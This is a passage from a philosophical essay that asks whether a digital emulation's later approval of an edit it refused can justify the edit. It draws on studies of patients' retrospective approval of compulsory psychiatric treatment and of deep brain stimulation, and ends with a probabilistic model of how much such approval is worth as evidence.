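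Stone did not think a patient's later thanks were enough to justify detention. Robitscher, a psychiatrist and lawyer who also reviewed the book, quotes a more careful version of Stone's argument. It asks whether a reasonable person who was that ill, and suffering that much, would give up some freedom in that particular institution for treatment with the results it usually has. Stone also required a serious, reliably diagnosed illness, a refusal that the patient was not competent to make, and a reasonable expectation of treatment in a decent institution.

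The thanks are therefore a forecast, and much of the justification for treatment depends on the theory's other conditions. A hospital could not meet them by giving its patients a drug that made everyone grateful. Ada's laboratory cannot meet them either, because her refusal was competent. The theory also would not justify restoring her saved state against her will. The restored Ada would very probably thank the laboratory, but it would again have overridden a competent refusal.

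### Wertheimer's more careful version

*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner et al., 1999) quotes the philosopher Alan Wertheimer on what later approval can show if it does not work as permission. He wrote that if a reasonable number of coerced patients come to approve, this does not remove the force of their earlier refusals, but it may show that doctors were "right not to place excessive value on the earlier refusal".

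Suppose a man refuses medication because he believes that the nurses are poisoning him. If he drops both the belief and the refusal once he is well, and most patients like him do the same, their refusals probably came from the illness. Their later statements are then evidence about how well they were judging when they refused. Wertheimer does not need to claim that these statements give the doctors permission retroactively, so he avoids the objections to later consent. A patient can also approve of the treatment and still have a complaint about being forced.

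Wertheimer's argument is about a practice, so one grateful patient does little to support it. It also requires a reason, independent of the approval, to trust the later judgement. In the example, that reason is that the nurses were not poisoning anybody. Without such a reason, a sect that kidnapped people and converted nine out of ten could argue that its captives' refusals had never deserved much weight.

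Nobody has found a mistake like that in Ada's refusal. She knew what the edit would do and how much she valued her evenings at home. The board is reasoning like the sect if it discounts her refusal only because she no longer agrees with it.

### Half of those who had said no

Early attempts to measure how many patients change their minds about compulsory treatment were weak. Gardner and colleagues describe one in which John Kane's team interviewed 75 involuntary patients, then reinterviewed the 35 who had objected most strongly before they were discharged. Their views had softened, but people chosen for an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time even if nothing has happened to them, an effect called regression to the mean.

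Gardner and colleagues studied a broader group, interviewing 433 patients within two days of admission to a psychiatric hospital in Pennsylvania or Virginia between 1992 and 1994. The group included 293 voluntary patients and 140 involuntary ones. The team interviewed about 270 of the 433 again some weeks after discharge, when they were living at home and were not legally required to accept treatment. At both interviews, the team asked patients whether they had needed to be in hospital.

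Of the 64 patients who said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) later said that they had needed it. Only nine of the 198 who had originally said they needed to be there (5%) changed their minds. The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because far more patients started out agreeing. But if the changes were only random day-to-day variation in people's answers, we would expect about as many switches in each direction, not 33 and nine.

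The 52% rate is for all patients who denied needing hospital, many of whom had entered it voluntarily, perhaps to satisfy a relative. Among those who were committed, 61% still denied needing it at the second interview. So 39% of the patients who most resemble Ada had changed their minds.

Patients who had felt coerced were also less likely to change their minds. Twenty of the 45 did (44%), compared with 13 of the 18 who had not felt coerced (72%). Pressure evidently did not produce agreement. Perhaps rough handling made patients resentful, or those who felt most coerced had been the most firmly opposed.

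The same pattern appears among people with eating disorders. In *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission*, 46 patients at first did not agree that they needed to be in hospital, and 20 of them agreed two weeks later. These patients were still on the ward, so some may have been saying what the staff wanted to hear.

### Whether a better mood explains the change

Patients who feel better after leaving hospital may look back more kindly on everything, including their admission. If so, "I needed it" would reflect a patient's mood and would not be evidence that the admission was needed. Gardner and colleagues realized they could test this, because a better mood should improve the answers to every question that asked patients to judge their admission, and the team had asked many of these at both interviews.

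The interviewers measured how coerced the patients felt with four questions about how much influence, control, choice and freedom they had. Another four questions were about fairness, such as whether people took the patients seriously and gave them a chance to speak. The interviewers also asked about threats, force, persuasion and promises, and about how the admission had made the patients feel.

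None of these answers changed significantly. Patients reported slightly more coercion and slightly less fairness at the second interview, whereas a brighter mood should have shifted both ratings the other way. Gardner and colleagues concluded that improved mood did not explain why patients changed their minds about needing hospital. They also thought "thank you" was a misleading name for the theory, because a patient could decide that the hospital had been necessary and still resent how she got there.

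This is a clever test, but some of the questions were about events, and being cheerful might not alter anyone's memory of a threat. The questions about fairness are more telling, because answering them required a judgement. Gardner and colleagues also could not rule out that many patients had been ambivalent from the start and admitted it only when nobody was pressing them to go into hospital. In that case, their views changed less than the numbers suggest.

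Ada might well pass a test like this. She could be glad of the edit and still say that the laboratory had ignored her, which would show that the edit had not made her pleased with everything. But the doubt about Ada is that a weaker attachment to her family could raise her opinion of the edit without changing her opinion of how the laboratory treated her.

### Patients who regained capacity

Stone's test depends on what patients say after they recover, but Gardner's team had not checked who had recovered. In a study at the Maudsley Hospital in London, published in 2009, the psychiatrist Gareth Owen and colleagues checked whether patients had regained "capacity", the legal term for being able to make a particular decision. They assessed whether a patient could understand the facts about the illness and the treatment, appreciate that these facts applied to her, reason with them, and express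 a choice.

The team interviewed 200 patients on admission and found that 115 lacked the capacity to decide about their main treatment. It saw 94 of these again at discharge or after a month, whichever came sooner, reassessed their capacity, and then asked whether the right decisions had been made for them. Of the 35 who had regained capacity, 29 (83%) said yes. Of the 49 who had not regained it but gave an answer, 20 (41%) said yes. Owen told Psychiatric News that these patients were still clear enough to have an opinion, though not to make the treatment decision.

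This is the best evidence for Stone's theory, since patients who recovered were twice as likely to approve. But the sample is small, and the true approval rate among recovered patients could plausibly be anywhere from 66% to 93%. Some of the 35 had also entered hospital informally, though of the 21 whom doctors had detained under the Mental Health Act, 17 agreed that the doctors had made the right decisions for them.

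A more serious difficulty is that the assessment may have favoured people who agreed with their doctors. To "appreciate" the facts, a patient more or less has to accept that she is ill and that treatment might help. A patient who rejects the diagnosis may fail this test, and she is also unlikely to say that the doctors were right to treat her. The assessors judged how patients reached their decisions, and did so before asking for their opinions about the treatment, which reduces the problem but probably doesn't remove it.

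An ethics board could easily make the same mistake with an emulation. If it counted an edit as successful only when the edited mind saw a good reason for it, the edited mind would approve of nearly every successful edit.

### A year after admission

Stefan Priebe and colleagues, also in 2009, reported a much less encouraging result from a larger study. They recruited involuntary patients at 22 English hospitals, interviewed 778 of them in the first week or so, and interviewed 396 of those again a year later. Asked to rate their admission from 0 ("entirely wrong") to 10 ("entirely right"), only 40% of the 396 gave it more than 5.

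Patients who were dissatisfied with their treatment in the first week were less likely to think a year later that the admission had been justified. Their diagnosis and the severity of their symptoms made no clear difference. Many of the later opinions therefore stemmed from what patients thought before the treatment had had much time to work. This is some evidence that treatment doesn't simply install an opinion, but it also means that part of the approval may reflect kind nurses or an easy-going temperament rather than any benefit from being detained.

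Patients who were coping worst at admission were more likely to approve later. We would expect this if approval depends partly on how much a person needed help. Someone who was managing fairly well may have been right that they didn't need to be in hospital.

### Why the rates differ so much

Samuel Law's team reviewed 19 articles for a conference in Tokyo and found that between 40% and 77% of patients viewed their involuntary treatment positively afterwards. The team found little research on why people's views change. Its summary appears in *Coercion in mental health care* (Sugiura, Herrman and colleagues, 2025). The rates below come from different groups of patients, who were asked different questions.

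| Patients | When asked | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, had denied needing hospital | Some weeks after discharge | They had needed hospital | 52% |
| The same, committed involuntarily | Some weeks after discharge | They had needed hospital | 39% |
| London, regained capacity | Discharge or one month | The right decisions were made | 83% |
| London, had not regained capacity | Discharge or one month | The right decisions were made | 41% |
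| English, involuntary | One year | The admission was right | 40% |

The approval rate depends a lot on whether we count only recovered patients. Among everyone who answered Owen's question, whether or not they had regained capacity, 49 of 84 (58%) approved. Priebe's team did not assess capacity, so its 40% includes both people who were well by then and people who were still very ill. Defenders of the "thank you" theory can reasonably argue that only the recovered patients test it. But 63% of the patients whom Owen's team saw again had not regained capacity, and a doctor deciding whether to detain someone cannot know whether that patient will.

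Drop-out could change the figures substantially. About half of the patients in Priebe's first interviews were missing from the follow-up a year later. The true approval rate among those first interviewed could therefore be anywhere from about 20%, if all the missing patients disapproved, to about 69%, if they all approved. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are angry with a hospital may well avoid its researchers.

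*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, which covers ten European countries, reports that 62.6% of 1,353 patients approved after three months, a figure between the English and London results. Approval also changes over time, though not always in the same direction. In Ireland, 72% of patients thought just before discharge that their involuntary admission had been necessary, and 60% thought so a year later. Researchers elsewhere have found that patients became more satisfied over time. An ethics board that asked Ada only once, a few months after the edit, would not know whether her approval was rising or falling.

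The wording of the question may matter most. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that, at discharge from two South African hospitals, two thirds of involuntary patients recognised that they had needed to be there, but only a little over a third of the same patients were pleased about it. A researcher could report either figure as the rate of "approval", but neither would show that the patients had consented, just as Husak's gladness about his divorce did not show that he had consented to it.

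Some patients who approve of their hospitalization afterwards already approved of it early on. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, found that nearly a third of the involuntary patients said soon after admission that they wanted to be in hospital. Researchers who asked them only afterwards would have counted them as having changed their minds.

Some patients' approval also depends on what other people told them. One patient in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories of patients* was sincerely glad of the forced admission, but apparently had to rely on what others said about how confused he or she had been, and asked, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" If the patient's judgement rests mainly on what the family and the doctors said, it adds little to what a researcher could have learned from them directly.

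### The patients who still object

Psychiatric treatment does not lead every patient to approve of it. In the Danish study *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025) interviewed nine people with schizophrenia as they were leaving hospital. None thought that the detention had been entirely necessary or an act of care. Looking back, they said they had been angry, stressed or perfectly well, but not psychotic. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is.

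*Patient experiences of coercion in mental healthcare* (Nyttingnes, Husum and colleagues, 2026) reviews 291 studies in which patients described coercion in their own words. At least one patient reported something negative in 279 of them, and at least one reported something positive in 167. Studies of involuntary admission had almost the same results whether researchers spoke to patients during the admission or afterwards. Nyttingnes and colleagues observe that a marked difference would have given the "thank you" theory some tentative support. However, they counted studies rather than patients, so a study of thirty patients is classified as reporting a positive experience whether one patient had one or twenty-nine did. Half the patients in a study could change their minds without altering its classification. The review is good evidence that resentment is widespread, but it can't be used to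 estimate how many patients later come to approve of their treatment.

Some patients still objected afterwards, which makes the others' approval more credible, as in the survey of people with locked-in syndrome. How patients were treated also seems to affect whether they later approve. In the ten European countries, 57.7% of those whom staff had medicated by force later approved of their admission, compared with 64.6% of the rest.

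But the high rate of objection in the larger studies is weaker evidence of independent judgement than it first appears. Most of the objectors in Owen's study had not regained capacity, so the treatment had not yet worked for them. Only the patients for whom it worked can show whether successful treatment leaves people free to condemn it, and just six of the 35 who regained capacity failed to endorse the decisions, which is too few to support much of a conclusion. I think it would go too far to say that treatment produces approval where it works and that disapproval marks its failures, because many of the patients in Gardner's study still felt coerced after they had decided that they needed the hospital. They had kept a standard by which they could criticise the people who treated them.

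What patients say after compulsory treatment is even weaker evidence about emulations. Antipsychotic drugs act imprecisely, and nobody designs them to improve a patient's opinion of being detained, whereas a precise edit might leave no emulation that objects to it.

### Restoring a capacity and creating a standpoint

Suppose a man who has trusted his sister for forty years becomes psychotic, decides she is poisoning him, and refuses all treatment. Doctors treat him anyway, and three months later he trusts her again and says the doctors were right to treat him. The treatment helped cause this opinion, but the attitudes behind it are much older. His sister, his friends and his letters can show that he cared about the same things before he fell ill.

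Ada's approval has no such support. It relies on attitudes that did not exist until the laboratory made the edit, and her oldest attitudes are the ones that led her to refuse. The edit corresponds to the man's illness, because each cooled someone's feelings for their family without giving them a reason. The comparison is harsh on the edited Ada, who has no delusions and reasons well, but it shows why we can't simply apply the 83% figure to her. Owen's patients had lost and then regained an ability they needed in order to decide, whereas Ada could already understand, appreciate, reason and choose before the edit.

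Capacity is a threshold, and once two people are over it, the cleverer one has no authority to decide for the other. Similarly, a woman's refusal of an operation at thirty does not become invalid because she is wiser at fifty. The laboratory might argue that an enhancement gives Ada more capacity, but that would not make her new opinion outrank her old one as a recovered patient's does. Better reasoning might make the edited Ada's opinion better evidence on some questions, such as whether a research plan will work, but it would not make her a better judge of what the calls home were worth.

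Treatment does not always restore an earlier outlook. Anorexia often begins in adolescence, and a woman who falls ill at thirteen and recovers at twenty-five has no adult outlook to go back to. Her treatment must have partly created the person who is now thankful for it. *Perceived Coercion and Change in Perceived Need for Admission* provides a hint that this matters. Among patients who had not agreed that they needed hospital, 17 of the 30 adults changed their minds within two weeks, but only three of the 16 patients under eighteen did. The younger patients may have had less of a healthy self to return to, or they may have been angrier with their parents.

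Yet many people would give some weight to the thanks of a woman who has been ill since she was thirteen. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, a review of the ethical literature, reports that many young patients are later grateful for treatment they resisted. It adds that such gratitude does not usually justify paternalism in medicine, although some writers treat anorexia as an exception. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* reports that many patients who disliked their time in hospital acknowledged that it had been necessary, particularly for getting them properly fed. Starvation can kill, and we can see that the patient is better off alive without relying on her new values. She is thankful for a benefit that her doctors, her parents and probably her younger self could also recognise. The only comparable benefit of Ada's edit is her research,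 and she had decided before the edit that the research did not justify it.

Some edits would be closer to treatment. Suppose a scanning error leaves an emulation convinced that his wife is an impostor, and he refuses a repair because he thinks she has arranged it. If a technician corrects the error and he recognises her, his approval is like that of the man who trusted his sister. It reflects a view he held before the error, and people who knew him then can check that he held it.

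But somebody has to decide what counts as a fault. The Danish patients did not accept that they had lost any capacity, while their doctors thought they had. A laboratory that profits from long working days could say that Ada had a concentration deficit and that the edit cured it. Before the edit, though, she could concentrate as well as she ever had, and nothing in her history suggests that she was ill.

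## What patients say when brain stimulation changes their wishes

Deep brain stimulation comes close to letting doctors make a recovered patient briefly ill again to see whether she changes her mind about her treatment, which psychiatrists cannot ordinarily do. A surgeon implants electrodes in the brain, and a stimulator in the chest sends them a weak current. *Losing Meaning* explains that a remote control can turn the device on and off and adjust its settings. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and less often for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

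In some patients, the stimulation also changes mood, motivation or tastes, so the same person can judge the change with the device on and with it off. This is the closest medical parallel to Ada's edit, but these patients are ill and agreed to the operation, and their doctors were not trying to change whom they loved.

Patients usually give their opinion of the device while it is running. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) contrasts this with drugs, which wear off between doses. Someone on pills decides every day whether to take the next one, often when the last has nearly stopped working. Stimulation continues until somebody stops it, so any change it makes to a patient's outlook may also affect her decision to keep it on. Ada is in the same position, because the edit is active whenever anyone asks her about it.

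### Which state to ask in

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons implanted his electrodes, the stimulation made him manic. He had delusions of grandeur, ran up serious debts and could no longer make competent decisions, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

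He could therefore live in a nursing home, sane but bedridden, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, because they considered him competent in that state. He chose the ward, so they had him legally committed there.

He made the choice beforehand and in the other state, so it does not show that he approved of his altered self. He may not even have liked the mania, and may have accepted it only so that he could get out of bed. His decision is like the one Ada would make if she asked for the edit knowing what she would lose. If he had later demanded to leave the ward, doctors who kept him there would have been following his earlier wishes over his present ones, as they do with a self-binding directive.

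The patient was not a neutral judge with the device switched off, either. A man who cannot get up may overrate walking, much as people buy too much food when they shop hungry. He was competent because he could understand and weigh the options, but he might have weighed them differently on a better day.

According to Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, Walter Glannon discusses the case in terms of autonomy, while Felicitas Kraemer thinks the patient's decision had more to do with authenticity, roughly the feeling of being oneself. Richter calls this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative and notes that Kraemer relies on one patient's testimony. That seems fair, since a patient might choose the ward because he feels more himself there or because he wants to wash and dress without help.

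### "A little happier"

*How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) discusses a patient who wanted more current because it felt good. According to Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, he was a 33-year-old German with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and his electrodes were in the nucleus accumbens, a central part of the brain's reward system. When the stimulator's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from one to five volts and asked him to rate his well-being and anxiety from 1 to 10.

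At one volt the patient's well-being was about 2 and his anxiety was 8. At four volts his well-being was 10, his anxiety had gone, and he said it was like being high on drugs. At five he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men settled on three volts, at which he felt more or less normal. The next day he asked Synofzik to turn it up before he went home, because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The patient eventually gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

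This man's case shows that Paul and Healy's problem of the rising score can arise in practice. His rating went from 2 to 10 in one session, and nothing in his life had changed except the voltage. The 10 was probably an accurate report of how he felt. But if an ethics board had asked him at that moment how his life was going, he might well have given a similar number, which would mostly have reflected the setting of his stimulator.

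His request the next day is harder to dismiss. He made it at three volts, in a roughly normal mood, after trying the higher setting. He had also complained at five volts, so the current had not simply made him approve of more current. But he had experienced the higher setting only briefly, so he knew little about what weeks of it would do to his work or his friendships. Synofzik and his co-authors did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they thought there was too little evidence that it would benefit him. They also argued that doctors need not exceed a therapeutic setting on request, since patients do not set their own pacemakers. That argument concerns what doctors owe their patients, and the man could still have been right about his own welfare.

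Nautilus also describes an American woman whose case appeared in the journal *Pain* in 1986. She had an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain and a control that let her stimulate herself. She found the stimulation erotic, turned it up almost to full power, and spent whole days pressing the button, until she had an open sore on her finger. Over two years she neglected her hygiene and lost all interest in her husband and children. Eventually her family pushed her to get help.

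Like Ada, she stopped caring about her family after someone intervened in her brain. Her frequent button presses show only that she wanted the current, so a researcher could not have used them to measure her approval. She could have been like Frankfurt's willing addict or his unwilling one, and someone would have had to ask her to find out which.

### When the battery runs down

The clearest example of a preference that depends on the current is one patient's taste for country music. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr B., a 59-year-old Dutch patient with a 46-year history of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, followed by behavioural therapy, reduced his symptoms from extremely severe to mild within six months. He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr.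 B. II", the new and improved version.

Mr B. had never cared much about music, though for decades he had liked the Beatles, Dutch-language songs and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years, walking up and down the room and feeling like the hero of a film. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites.

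Mantione and colleagues considered whether Cash had become a new obsession. They thought not, because Mr B. felt no anxiety before listening and no distress when something prevented him. It also seems unlikely that he went back to the Stones because he expected to, since nobody had announced a test. (He may have noticed his old anxiety returning, however, and guessed that the battery was flat.)

So the taste went away when the stimulators were switched off, but his approval of it may not have. Mantione and colleagues report what he played then, but not what he thought of being a Johnny Cash fan. He could have put on a Stones record and still been glad of his Cash collection, as someone with a cold can be glad she owns good wine she doesn't feel like drinking. To test approval, a doctor would have to switch the device off and ask the patient about his life with it on.

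If a patient still approved with the device off, we would have good reason to believe him, since the current could not be producing his answer at the time. If he withdrew his approval, the result would be harder to interpret, because switching off Mr B.'s device also brings back a severe illness. A man with severe obsessions might condemn his calmer self for being careless about the things he now fears. The illness would therefore give us some reason to prefer the verdict he gave with the device on. Ada was well before her edit, so we have no similar reason to prefer the verdict she gave after it.

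Switching the stimulator off does not always bring back the earlier person. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient with no history of bipolar disorder whose mania continued long after the stimulation had stopped. The current may also cause lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Patients who have lived with a stimulator for years will still remember those years when it is off, and may have changed because of them. So the patient who answers with the device off is not quite the patient who agreed to the operation, whereas an emulation's saved state would be exactly as it was before the edit.

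### Feeling more or less like oneself

Not all patients welcome the change, even while the device is running. In *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues (2017) interviewed 17 Australians who had received stimulators for Parkinson's disease. Eight described some estrangement from themselves, though often only occasionally. Four felt none, and the other five gave answers too unclear to classify.

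One woman became manic and impulsive after the operation and attempted suicide. She said she could no longer be the real her, and that she hated the implant and wished she could "pull it out". After doctors turned up another woman's stimulation, she set off on foot to join her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I wasn't me, and I knew I wasn't me," she recalled. At least some people can therefore recognise and reject a change that a device is making to them. But both women kept enough of their old outlook to object.

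More of the estranged patients had what Gilbert and colleagues call "restorative" estrangement. They felt that the device had restored something the disease had taken, but had also made them strange in other ways. One man said it had made him almost the person he was before, but he also described bouts of uncontrollable emotion in which he felt he had lost his true self. A woman felt so young and strong that she tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. She was sincerely confident in her new body, and she learned she was wrong when she tried to move the table. Ada may never get such a clear test of her belief that she has lost nothing important at home.

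All eight estranged patients had felt before surgery that the disease was taking over their lives, while the four who had not felt this way reported no estrangement. But the team spoke to them between one and six years after their operations, and the treatment may have affected how they remembered their earlier feelings about the disease.

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often say they have become themselves. *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* reports interviews with 14 patients, one of whom said of the moment after the device came on, "now I am back again". *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder*, a later interview study, found that patients and their carers both described the patients as more themselves. It rejects the phrase "personality changes" and argues that the treatment allows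 a person's self to develop and emerge.

Mr B. had been ill since he was about thirteen, so, like some patients with anorexia, he had no healthy adult self to return to. "New and improved" may therefore describe him better than "back again". If a patient feels at home in a self he has never been before, the feeling cannot come from recognising an earlier one.

Some patients also came to care less. One of the 14 reported feeling happier, less anxious and "somewhat more indifferent". *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, which covers 18 patients, reports more trust and self-confidence, but also a less reflective way of doing things and a "more careless stance". For people who have spent their days checking and washing, this is largely a relief. But it limits what we can learn from their contentment, because someone who worries less about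 everything will also worry less about how she has changed. An edit that made Ada calmer in general would likewise make her less likely to complain about any part of it.

### Whose perspective counts

Some writers think the patient's own verdict should settle whether a change is acceptable. According to *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017), Synofzik and Schlaepfer argued in 2008 that the only ethically decisive question was whether patients themselves regard the changes as good or bad. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) take a similar view in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*. They say that people often have to revise their idea of who they are, for instance after a divorce or the death of a spouse, and that what matters is whether a patient finds the change disruptive or liberating.

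De Haan and colleagues object that a manic patient may find his mania wonderfully liberating, and the Parkinson's patient from 2004 shows how serious this objection is. His doctors first decided which state allowed him to judge, instead of just asking how he felt about being manic. They based that decision on his competence, not his satisfaction.

De Haan and colleagues also distinguish feeling authentic from thinking a change is good. A patient may dislike how blunt she has become and still say that this is who she really is. They criticise the view that a change belongs to a person if she can fit it into a coherent story of her life, because "this is a side effect" and "this is who I am" can both make a good story. Ada would say "this is who I am", while her husband would probably call the change a side effect. The structural and historical accounts of autonomy disagree about the same problem.

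### What families notice

In two patients, relatives saw a change that the patients had missed. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's disease whose movement improved dramatically. Neither complained of side effects, but their families reported harmful behaviour caused by hypomania, a milder form of mania. The hypomania went away when the doctors changed the stimulation settings. If the doctors had relied on the patients' satisfaction, they would have recorded two complete successes.

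Families can be wrong too, or have interests of their own. *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery*, a 2025 review, notes that a patient's recovery can unsettle a household long organised around caring for her. A husband may complain that his wife has become selfish because she now goes out without him. Ada's husband also has a personal stake, since he lost most of his evening calls. But he is still a good source on how she behaves when she does call, and the edit has not changed his memory or his standards.

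*A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* offers a better method than asking who is pleased. The study followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease and their care partners, using rating scales based on the characteristics each patient most feared losing. After the operation, both the patients' and the partners' ratings rose over time. Because the scales were based on the patients' fears, the ratings did not depend on what the patients had come to value after treatment. The partners' ratings also provided a check from people who had not received brain stimulation.

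These results are reassuring about Parkinson's disease, but ratings can rise across a group even when a few people in it lost exactly what they were afraid of losing. Ada would have said she was afraid of losing her closeness to her family. If the board asked her to rate that closeness now, she might honestly give it a 2 and add that she doesn't mind.

### How often it happens

The published cases don't show how often stimulation changes what people want, because doctors write up the patient who falls in love with Johnny Cash's music and not the patients whose tastes stay the same. Gilbert and Goddard's team puts the number of people with stimulators at more than 100,000. Suppose journals have described 100 whose wishes changed drastically. If those are the only ones, the rate is about one in a thousand. If doctors publish only one such case in fifty, it is about one in twenty. Leentjens,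 Horstkötter and de Wert warn of this publication bias and mention a proposal for central registers of all patients who receive stimulation that is not yet an established treatment for their condition.

The interview studies at least give the total number of patients interviewed, but it is small. Eight of 17 patients (47%) felt estranged. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to about 70%, even if the 17 were typical.

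Frederic Gilbert, who led those interviews, is also the best-known sceptic about such changes. In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that ethicists had built a large debate on very little evidence. Pugh and colleagues report that only 12.5% of the first-hand studies significantly supported a link between stimulation and changes in personality or related traits, and that the eight studies that investigated this link all lacked a control group. In a reply to critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble*, the same three researchers add that unfounded warnings could frighten people away from an operation that would help them.

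Recent reviews mostly agree that drastic changes are uncommon. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, from December 2025, says that shifts in personality or identity are not the norm and are usually mild and temporary. *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* calls transformative changes rare, but it cites decades of clinical experience and gives no rate. The literature also still contains more argument than evidence. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, another 2025 review, included 77 publications, of which 65 were opinion pieces, literature reviews or similar pieces, ten were interview studies and two contained original quantitative data.

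These findings are compatible with Gilbert's interviews, because nearly half of a group of patients may sometimes feel unlike themselves while very few change in ways that would alarm their families. How common these changes are matters less for judging approval than for deciding whether to have the operation. To judge approval, we would need to know how many of the patients who changed for the worse were still glad, and none of these studies counted them.

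### Whether the device is the cause

Gilbert and Goddard's team does not think stimulation alone explains why patients feel estranged. Parkinson's disease also changes people as it progresses. Doctors usually adjust a patient's drugs after the operation, and some of those drugs can change behaviour too. Almost 17% of Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists develop compulsive behaviour such as gambling or overeating. A patient may also find it hard to get used to being well.

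Pugh and colleagues explain why switching the device on and off often cannot show whether stimulation changed a patient's personality directly. If her personality changed while her symptoms stayed the same, and changed back when the device was turned off, the current would be the likely cause. But symptoms and personality usually change together, so the current may have altered her personality directly, or she may have changed because she was no longer ill. To tell which, researchers would need a comparison group who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such people are hard to find because doctors often reserve the operation for patients whom nothing else has helped.

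Pugh and colleagues doubt that the answer matters much morally, since a troubling change is troubling whatever caused it. That is reasonable for deciding whether to warn patients, but less convincing for deciding how much weight to give a patient's approval. Mr B. said that Johnny Cash seemed to go together with the stimulation, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that the songs may have suited his new confidence. If so, he came to love them much as other people do, by hearing something that fitted his life. If the current acted directly on his reward system, his taste is more like Ada's love of long days. His confidence also depended on the stimulator, so on either explanation he would have gone back to the Rolling Stones when the battery ran down.

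## How an emulation's approval could be tested

An emulation's approval is strong evidence that an edit was acceptable only if people seldom approve of bad edits, so a board judging edits has to estimate how often they do.

### Two hundred edits

Suppose a laboratory edits 200 emulations, and half of the edits are good. Of the 100 emulations with good edits, 99 are glad they were edited, as are 30 of the 100 with bad edits. A board that knows only that an emulation is glad should therefore raise its estimate of the probability that the edit was good from 50% to about 77% (99 of 129).

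Now suppose the edits themselves promote approval, so that 85 of the hundred people with bad edits are glad. Of the 184 glad people, only 99, or 54%, have good edits, so the board learns almost nothing from their approval.

An objection is still informative. Only 16 people object, but 15 of them had bad edits, so an objection makes it about 94% likely that the edit was bad.

| | 30% of people with bad edits are glad | 85% of people with bad edits are glad |
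|---|---|---|
| Chance the edit was good, if the person is glad | 77% | 54% |
| Chance the edit was bad, if the person objects | 99% | 94% |

In general, if p is the chance that an edit was good before anyone asks, g the share of good edits that people welcome, and b the share of bad edits that they welcome, then

P(good, given approval) = pg ÷ (pg + (1 − p)b)

Even odds that an edit is good are a generous starting assumption. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects that most experimental changes to an emulation's software would leave it cognitively impaired or mentally ill. If only one edit in ten is good, approval raises the chance that an edit is good to 27% when people welcome 30% of bad edits, and to 11% when they welcome 85%. The board should also start with lower odds in Ada's case because she refused.

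These sums require a way to tell good edits from bad ones without asking whether the edited person is glad. If "good" just meant "approved", then by definition nobody would ever approve of a bad edit. Wertheimer's argument about psychiatric patients needed independent support for the same reason. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, use a separate standard when they advise against creating a mind that would probably be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation. A board could also use misery as its standard, or the values the person held before the edit, but it has to choose one, and b may differ depending on the choice.

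A laboratory might estimate b from accidents. Some scans will go wrong and leave people with faults that almost anyone would call harmful, such as patchy memory. If most of these people say they are glad to be as they are, the board should expect many people with bad edits to say the same. The estimate would be rough, because Ada's edit changed her attachments and a memory fault might not.

### Keeping only the grateful

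Approval is even weaker evidence if a laboratory can discard the copies who object. Suppose it makes ten copies of Ada and gives each a slightly different version of the same edit. The versions have the same main effect, so they are all good or all bad, but small differences affect whether a copy approves. Even if each copy has only a 30% chance of approving of a bad edit, the chance that at least one of the ten does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, provided their answers are independent. The laboratory can then present a copy who approves to the board and delete the others.

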